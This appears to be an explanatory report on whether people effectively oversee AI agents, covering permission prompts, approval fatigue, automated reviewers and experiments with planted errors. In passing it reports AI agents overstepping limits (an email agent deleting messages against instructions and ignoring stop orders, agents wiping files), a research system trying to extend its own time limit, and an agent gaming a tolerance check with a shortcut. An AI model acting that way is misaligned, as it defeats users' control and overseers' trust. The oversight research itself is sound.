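# Will People Audit Autonomous AI Systems, and What Can Policy Secure?

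## What auditing an AI agent asks of a person

Auditing an AI agent means examining what the agent did, comparing it with a standard and reporting the result. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal set by a person, largely without further instruction. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text, an agent can log into accounts, run programs, edit files and spend money, so its mistakes directly affect someone's records or bank balance. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act, company policies and the agents' own interfaces all depend on people to catch those mistakes.

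A person may oversee an AI system or audit it. An overseer is assigned to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. An auditor examines what the system did and reports on it, usually later, and an outside auditor does not work for the organisation being examined. In a large company these may be separate jobs, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's user is often also its overseer, so the same person wants the task finished and has to be suspicious of how the agent finishes it.

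### One mailbox, from goal to action

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study by Passi and Singh that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, divides an agent's work into goal, plan and execution. A user who wants to clear a crowded mailbox, for example, writes the goal in plain language, such as "get rid of what I no longer need". A large language model, the text-generating system at the agent's core, interprets that sentence and breaks it into steps, perhaps listing the messages, sorting them by sender and age, keeping anything from a colleague and deleting the rest. A second layer of software carries out the steps by sending commands to the mail program. The user has delegated both the deleting and the judgement about what to delete. The plan may not match what the user meant, so that three years of letters from a landlord are treated as clutter, or the execution may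 depart from the plan.

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted more than 200 messages from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence laboratory who works on AI safety. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, attributes the failure to the size of her real inbox, which was too large for the agent to keep following the instruction it had followed during the trial. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue ordered the agent to stop while it went on deleting. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

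### Where a person can check

The first chance to intervene comes before the run. Passi and Singh call this steering, and they distinguish guidance, which tells the agent how to proceed, from configuration, which sets what it can do. Yue's instruction was guidance. Letting the agent read mail but not delete it would have been configuration, and that limit would have held however long the inbox was. A configured limit also needs to be one the agent cannot change. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research in 2024, some experiments ran past the time limit the team had set, and the system tried to edit the code to extend it.

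During a run, an agent can pause and show a permission prompt, which is a request for a person to approve one action before the agent takes it. This lets the person prevent harm just before it would happen, which is the best time to intervene, but people who face many prompts tend to stop reading them.

A person can also watch the agent work. Many agents display a plan, a list of actions or a scrolling log, but they move so fast that they are several steps ahead while the watcher is still interpreting one. A few well-chosen signs help more than a complete feed. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh visited, an agent had to classify the leg movements of walking fruit flies, and the lead researcher checked a plot of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something earlier in the analysis had gone wrong. But the plot could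 look fine even when every label was off by one video frame.

After an agent finishes a task, a person can audit it by reading its log, but the log can be long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which researchers asked a system of five cooperating agents which two American cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log came to 7,230 words. Few users will read that much to confirm two place names, yet checking only the answer can miss a lot. In another fly task, an agent had to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those speeds across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group mean, so the result fell within the allowed tolerance, and the team found the shortcut only when it went through the agent's steps.

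The last check comes from outside the organisation. An outside auditor has less at stake in the answer, but sees only what the organisation hands over. Passi and Singh therefore want deployers (the organisations that use an AI system, as distinct from the provider that built it) to insist on access to logs and on independent review before they adopt an agent. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that much oversight happens over a longer period than a single action. A radiologist corrects one report, a developer notices over weeks that a model is drifting, and a compliance officer can order retraining.

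### Four conditions, of which willingness is one

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It uses that purpose to derive four conditions that a person must meet for checking at any of these points to do some good.

The first condition is causal power, which means the overseer can make a difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button gives them this power, but a broken one or a workplace that ignores their reports does not. The second, epistemic access, is knowing enough about the situation to see what needs doing and when. The third, self-control, is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion or the job itself can take this away. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, even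 a conscientious watcher lacks self-control in this sense. The fourth, fitting intentions, means that the person wants to reduce the risk and will make the effort.

On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and one who also has fitting intentions is effective. All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. Their conditions are therefore more useful for diagnosing a failure than for certifying that a particular arrangement is safe.

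Willingness belongs to the fourth condition. It is necessary, because someone who will not make the effort will fail even if they can see everything the agent does and are able to stop it. But Yue's case shows that willingness alone is not enough. She was willing and expert, and she could see the problem, but for the first crucial minutes she had no means of stopping it. Sterz and colleagues say motivation also helps with knowledge and self-control, because a motivated person keeps looking. They do not list it as helping with causal power, and it is hard to see how it could.

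Gaube and colleagues include formal assignment in their definition of oversight. In their view, oversight never arises by accident, because someone has to designate the overseers, train them and give them a place in the organisation. But formal assignment alone satisfies none of the four conditions. A person can be willing to check, able to check, allowed to act on the findings or assigned to the task without the other three. Oversight is nominal when the person assigned to it lacks the time, knowledge, authority or attention to change the outcome. Passi and Singh warn that such people are likely to be blamed for failures they are poorly placed to prevent.

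### Automation bias, fading attention and lost practice

Even a well-intentioned overseer with good tools misses things, and psychologists documented two of the reasons long before AI agents existed.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when evidence against it is at hand. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured it with 80 students at a simulated flight deck. The students kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and tracked their position on a map through 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew the aid could err but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments. Students followed it 3.92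 times out of six on average, and nearly a quarter followed it every time.

The students who used the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. But the aid also introduced a kind of error that had hardly existed without it. Students made this kind of error even though they underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81 percent of events when it caught 94 percent. A deployer who looks only at the total number of correct responses will not notice the new errors.

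The vigilance decrement is the decline in detection when people watch for rare events over a long period. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces its study to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a simulated display for two hours and report occasional signals. Their accuracy dropped by about 10 percent in the first half hour, then kept falling more slowly. Even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*. Someone reading an AI agent's log is also looking for rare events, but a log has more in it than a radar screen, so the half-hour figure may not carry over.

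*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) concludes from Mackworth's work that no one can effectively watch for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour, a stronger claim than a 10 percent drop might seem to justify. The paper's main argument is about practice and does not depend on that claim. Designers of industrial plants automated what they could and left the operator the rest, mainly watching the system and taking over when it failed. Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practices, and manual skill decays without use. Operators learn how a plant behaves only by running it and seeing the results. They also need time to get a feel for what the plant is currently doing, so manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control. The first people to monitor an automated plant rely on what they learned from running it by hand, but their successors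 will not have that experience.

A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot retrace the computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can at most judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and observed that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may require the most training for the people who monitor them.

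Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents. A programmer who delegates coding to an agent gets less practice at the reasoning needed to review the agent's code. Their paper is a position paper, and part of its evidence comes from people writing essays with chatbots, which is quite different from supervising an agent. The mechanism is still plausible, and it implies that better agents will not simply make oversight easier. Passi and Singh expect highly reliable agents to be harder to oversee in one respect, because their users grow complacent.

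### What people say, what they do and what they keep doing

Whether people will check AI agents is three questions, and each needs its own evidence. The first is what people say they do or would do. Surveys and interviews answer that, and they are the only way to learn that a reviewer is bored, worn out or resentful. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* discusses a survey in which 1,488 workers described the mental effects of using AI tools. Such reports are weak evidence that checking took place. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and when the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, some "remembered" cues that had never appeared. In Skitka's study, students who had the aid reported the same effort as students who did not.

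Experiments can measure what people do when someone asks them to check. The researcher knows where the errors are and can compute a catch rate, the share of harmful or wrong actions that a reviewer stops. This evidence is much stronger, but it comes from short sessions under unusual conditions. Skitka's trials totaled 67 minutes, and the participants were students earning course credit.

The third question is what people still do after months, when the novelty has gone and nothing has broken for a while. Only evidence from real work can answer it, such as logs of approvals and overrides, auditors' reports, and errors that surface later. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list long-term performance among the things to measure. Habits on the job can differ a lot from what the designers intended. Bainbridge knew of an automated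 plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process back to manual.

The pilots also supply a first hint about policy. Making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable of their own accord double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This correlation was found after the fact, and conscientious people may just be more careful in general. Still, the difference between imposed and felt accountability matters for law. A legislator can require a stop button, a readable log, a training course and a named overseer. Fitting intentions, as Sterz and colleagues observe, have little direct equivalent in the text of the European Union's AI Act, and it is not clear what a clause that created them would look like. The two questions to ask of the evidence are therefore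 whether people will do this work and keep doing it, and which of the necessary conditions a rule can create.

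## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Software developers probably have more practice than anyone else at supervising AI agents, because a coding agent may ask for their approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. A coding agent writes, runs and repairs programs. Its language model proposes an action, and software called the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. A session can repeat this loop hundreds of times, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). Nothing happens until the harness acts, so a person can step in just before it does.

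### How a permission prompt works

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its manual mode, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the harness stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The developer sees the proposed command and can allow it once, refuse it, or allow it and create a standing rule that the harness need not ask again about commands of that kind. Developers can also write rules by hand to allow certain commands, forbid them or always ask about them. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness enforces these rules whatever the model tries to do. They are therefore configuration, whereas Summer Yue's request that her email agent wait for her was only guidance.

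In other modes, the agent asks for approval less often. One mode lets it edit files in the project folder without asking, and another, called bypass permissions, turns off nearly all prompts. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and it normally edits nothing until the developer approves it.

Auto mode replaces the developer with a second AI model, which checks proposed actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond the request. When it blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the developer. When Anthropic introduced this mode earlier in 2026, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code still asked by default about every file change and command. Auto mode became the default on most plans in August, and recent versions start in it on every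 plan.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence behind that change. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93 percent the company reported in its earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company takes the figure as a sign that many people click by reflex, but the approval rate alone cannot show this, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve 99.9 percent.

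Many users also find ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. Five percent allowed any such command, and another 43 percent allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python. Anthropic regards the two as practically equivalent, since a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can. Someone who writes a broad rule to avoid routine prompts will also not be asked about the commands that need review. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62 percent of users had at some time switched the prompts off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

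Approval fatigue is the shift from reading requests to approving them by habit as their number grows. Developers report experiencing it. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed them and 20.6 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 13 of 16 participants used the "Always Allow" button simply to get rid of prompts.

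Carefulness in reviewing an agent's code does not seem to carry over to approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not reliably different from the 67 percent among everyone else. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 percent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than others did for six of the seven types of action.

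Some of these developers may be supervising in another way. In the same survey, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, which could make each approval prompt seem redundant. But watching works only for mistakes that unfold slowly enough to interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* also reports that experienced Claude Code users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

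### One dangerous command for each tester

A researcher can test whether reviewers are reading by planting an error, which is a deliberate mistake with a known right answer. Anthropic did this in a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the words on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with what auto mode did when it received the same commands.

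The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

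Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the 937 auto mode stopped alone. That raises the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers caught only those six, about 5 percent, of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, although six cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

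The extra 0.6 points comes from people who review everything, including the harmless commands. We can't tell from it what the same people would add if auto mode handled the routine commands and showed them only the doubtful ones. They might pay closer attention to a rare question, or they might assume the machine had already caught anything serious, as Skitka's students did when they had an automated aid.

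About 17 percent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Still, the drop is consistent with approval fatigue. The early rate is at least as troubling, because about 83 percent of testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had much time to tire. Fewer prompts might have prevented the decline, but most testers would still have approved the command.

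### Whether the result applies to real work

The testers had little reason to care, because the project was not theirs, they had no files to lose, and they could reasonably guess that nothing in a test environment would do real harm. They could see the command and had the power to refuse it, so they most plausibly lacked the fourth condition that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, an intention to reduce the risk. A developer working on her own company's database may be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert than someone working alone.

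The planted commands were also obviously dangerous, and many real mistakes are not. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, auto mode had identified the risk but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean something up without meaning for it to overwrite shared work. A user's main advantage over any automated reviewer is that she knows what she meant. The testers were working on someone else's project and lacked that knowledge, so the experiment did not test the judgement that a real user is best placed to make.

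In the same earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, so its catch rate does not come from blocking everything.

A comparison of real sessions agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. But users choose the mode, and some choose manual review because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure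 and verifies each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, does the same before the agent posts comments on a colleague's code. If many users behave like this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if people review them well.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and customers get more out of it when the agent runs for hours without stopping. In the announcement that reports the experiment, the company also says that business customers who adopted auto mode deliver about 25 percent more code changes for review. Yet it still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, and it concedes in the engineering post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. This advice makes sense only if the people who review high-stakes changes are far more careful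 than the testers were. Some of them surely are, but the experiment did not measure their catch rate.

Outside commentators have mostly accepted the finding about people but questioned the one about auto mode. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that asking someone to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He would rather run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* highlights the earlier figure of 17 percent.

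The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so wide that the ordering probably holds despite all these objections for developers who click through prompts out of habit. Real users would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to reach 89 percent. The experiment doesn't show whether the ordering would hold for a careful engineer who reviews ten important actions a week.

An organisation can require a person to approve every action, and its records will then contain an approval for each one. Claude Code already has a similar setting. In organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, sessions start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. The setting gives a person the decision and the power to refuse, but it cannot make them read the command.

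### Rules that send the decision back

If people tire of answering the same question, they could answer it once, in advance, with a rule such as "never delete anything". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, travel, purchases and personal data. Eleven were part of the assistant's assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond the request, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The prompts described each action in plain language.

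Yan compared three designs. One group of 34 participants approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For another 44, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

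These 35 people wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", so they still had to make most decisions through prompts during the day. The rule-writers approved 133 of the 199 prompts they saw about overreach (67 percent), while the people who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 (40 percent).

Part of that difference arises because cautious participants who chose "never" blocked the action automatically without seeing a prompt, so the count of approvals included only the more permissive participants. But the rule-writers also did worse when Yan counted every case of overreach, including the 31 that their "never" rules blocked. They stopped about 40 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent for participants who decided on each action. They did worse than the group that had the AI model's help too, but that difference was not statistically reliable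 after correction for multiple tests.

The rules on private information are the clearest case. Every action involving private information in the script was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without affecting the assigned tasks. Participants could not know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When the assistant then asked to read their private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 prompts for overreaching actions that they had said before the session the assistant should never take.

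The rule-writers may have approved more because a request that sounds alarming in the abstract can look helpful in the middle of a task. For example, checking a bank account seems sensible when someone is planning a trip budget. This explanation is simpler than approval fatigue, which fits poorly because the study took about 11 minutes on average and the rule-writers saw fewer prompts than the people who decided on everything (an average of 10.9 against 18). Yan's data are not enough to determine why the rule-writers approved more. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so they would probably not have noticed that one arrangement protected them less.

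The study's limits make its result milder than it first appears. No participant's own money or messages were at stake. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. The study also counts any action outside the original request as overreach. All 31 rule-writers who were asked to approve phoning the airport to confirm the flight said yes, which is hard to call a failure of oversight. A user who approves an extra purchase has arguably extended the request. Letting the assistant read bank records and private messages is more worrying, because the user can't undo the disclosure.

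Yan's participants were still much better at refusing than Anthropic's testers. When they had to decide on every action, they refused 60 percent of the overreach. The two rates are not directly comparable because the actions were different, and two features of Yan's design would make people look more attentive. Participants read prompts that described in ordinary words what would happen, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they often saw actions worth refusing. Anthropic's testers reviewed a series of technical commands that included only one dangerous command, which is much closer to the conditions in which Mackworth's radar watchers lost their concentration.

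### When the prompt does not show the damage

A developer who reads every prompt may still not learn what she is approving. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. Agents had wiped whole drives, replaced working code with empty stubs and exposed passwords. The researchers judged that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user let the agent act without asking, often in what developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt gave the user too little information.

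An approval prompt usually shows a command but not its effect. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace a single word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of chained instructions, with an option never to be asked again about that editing command. Someone willing to check may still lack the understanding needed to do so, which Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. People who keep seeing uninformative prompts eventually learn that reading them is a waste of time.

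Public reports can't show how often approval prompts fail, because developers write about lost files but seldom about bad commands they refused. Failed user review was also the least common of the three causes that the researchers counted, behind mistakes by the model (168 reports) and weaknesses in the harness (218). But the reports do show the harm that can follow when a check fails. In 40 percent of the cases where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover files or secrets.

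Zhong and colleagues propose asking the user fewer questions and making most mistakes reversible. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes as provisional. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, altered, moved or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. The system interrupts earlier only for access that nobody can undo, such as reading a secret key. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves in eight, and in the other three the changes remained provisional until the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The tests did not measure whether people would read the final list carefully, although the list at least describes what happened to their files.

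### The questions people do consider

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of individual actions but reject 39 percent of plans, which describe what the agent intends to do overall. They are thirteen times as likely to reject a plan as an individual action.

Developers reject two plans in five, which would be hard to do without reading them. This is good evidence that they are willing to consider some of an agent's questions, and that they care about its work even though they are indifferent to permission prompts. But nobody planted dangerous steps in these plans, so the figure doesn't measure how often developers catch them. A developer who rejects a plan chooses to keep planning and tells the agent what to change, so many rejections are ordinary revisions, perhaps reflecting a preference for a different design. A developer who is arguing about the design may still overlook a line that deletes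 a database. Users who ask for a plan have also already chosen to stop and think.

A plan comes once, at a natural pause, while prompts come every few seconds in the middle of other work. A plan also gives the person approving it more information. These differences probably matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things that agents ask people to approve, and single raw commands, the most common type of prompt, among the least informative. The survey by Wu and colleagues fits this ranking. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve four risky types of action without checking them, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

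Above all, reviewing a plan helps developers get the result they want, which they already care about. When Wu and colleagues asked why people interrupted their agents, 65 percent said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 51 percent said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers readily step in to correct the work, but a permission prompt requires them to judge security risks, which many have neither the training nor the patience to do.

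People approving an agent's actions do pay some attention to danger. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6 percent said the same of requests they did not expect. These are self-reports, and the testers' performance gives reason to discount them. Still, they match the behaviour of the engineers who switch back to manual review for live systems and for messages to colleagues. People seem most willing to check when requests for approval are rare, the consequences are clear and a mistake would be hard to undo.

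In Claude Code, the first option on the plan approval screen is normally to accept the plan and continue in auto mode, so one considered decision can replace dozens of prompts. But the agent may still deviate from the plan, or follow it and do the work badly, and the developer will find out only by examining the result.

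## Checking an agent's finished work

Reviewing finished work should be easier than answering permission prompts, because the reviewer can see the whole result and take her time. She usually also has a stake in the result, unlike the testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment, but wanting to find mistakes doesn't guarantee that she will. Two experiments published in late 2026 planted errors, one in code written for programmers and the other in advice given to physicians, and measured how well people caught them.

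### A defect that passes the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each task called for a single function, such as one that calculates what a member owes. Once the agent had written the code, participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent about it. They could submit it only after it passed automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these checks covered just the basics.

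In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a blatant fault, such as returning an empty result, which made the checks fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect: the code looked plausible and passed the checks but violated a written requirement. Participants did one task of each type in a first round, saw how their three solutions had done, and then did a second round.

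The blatant faults caused little difficulty, partly because nobody could move on until the checks passed. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They mostly did not know when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 for code that still had the defect and 4.30 for code that participants had fixed, so a team leader will learn very little by asking people whether they are sure.

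The result depended so much on the defect that 39 percent should not be treated as a general rate. Nine of the 12 people who had a silent defect in the billing task caught it. In another task, the agent's code treated back-to-back classes in the same room as one long class, and only one person in 12 noticed. How people missed the defects is probably more informative than the average.

### Plenty of checking, aimed at the wrong thing

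In the billing task, the function had to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancellations. The agent's code also ignored refunds. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the total was zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, nor might testing a cancelled charge, although that test sounds relevant.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 71 attempts.

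| How the attempt ended | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone and missed the defect | 6 |
| Made only general checks and missed it | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the broken one | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did more than the study required. The most common way to fail was to make a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. One participant told the agent to handle edge cases, and another had it write tests and then ran them. Delegating the tests can be sensible, but the person still has to know what the tests leave out. A more successful participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried an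 input that did, and saw the code fail. In five attempts, participants had the wrong result on the screen and did not notice that it was wrong.

More skilled programmers caught more of the silent defects. Beginners caught 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Bainbridge's point about lost practice also applies here. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that their coding skills were already "getting rusty".

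People who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62 percent, compared with 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measures diligence by clicks and keystrokes could therefore rate the people who fixed the defect as less diligent than those who did not.

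The catch rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen their first results. They were no more likely to go beyond the compulsory checks, but they recognised and fixed more of the defects. This suggests that people can learn to check better from feedback. But one participant said the first results made them suspect a trap. In ordinary work, people don't usually have that suspicion or find out within the hour which defects they missed.

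### Neglect by choice and neglect that goes unnoticed

Before the experiment, the same researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. Some had done so on purpose. One skipped checking when rushing to finish, and another used AI output directly only when the task was unimportant. A third knew they were not checking and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. These people had weighed the effort of checking against the benefit, perhaps correctly. An employer who disagrees can allow more time or make the consequences of a mistake clearer.

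People noticed other lapses only afterwards. One interviewee said that when they were really busy, they might not realise they had stopped thinking. Another noticed only when the AI cited an article that did not exist. The same person can neglect one task deliberately and another without noticing, so these are not two types of reviewer. But the difference matters for improving review, because a reminder to be careful may work on someone who has chosen to skip a check but will do little for someone who has already run the tests and believes the job is done. Most of the failures in the experiment were of the second kind.

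Participants had some sense of their own effort. The sixteen who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the defect. Asking reviewers whether they checked a piece of work as carefully as usual may therefore be more useful than asking whether they are confident in it.

Several interviewees said that a visible failure made them pay attention again. The experiment gives some support to this but suggests that the effect wears off fast. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a blatant fault, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, and the overall catch rate was about the same before a blatant fault (39 percent) as after it (40 percent). If the pattern holds up in a larger study, a single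 success is enough to put people at ease, so failures would do little to keep them checking an agent that succeeds most of the time.

### Physicians with a failing assistant

The programmers who missed defects may not have known enough to spot them. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested people with medical training in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but scripted its advice to get steadily worse. It was right on 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

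Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before giving their own answer. The other half had to classify the sound first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call this technique cognitive forcing, and it is often proposed as a way to reduce automation bias. A physician who has already listened to the heart and formed a view should be less likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

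Accuracy across both groups fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Since half the recordings were normal, someone who guessed would have scored about 50 percent. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help. In the last block, where every correct answer required overruling the AI, participants who answered first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. Each group had 24 people and results varied widely within both, so this is weak evidence that the technique did harm.

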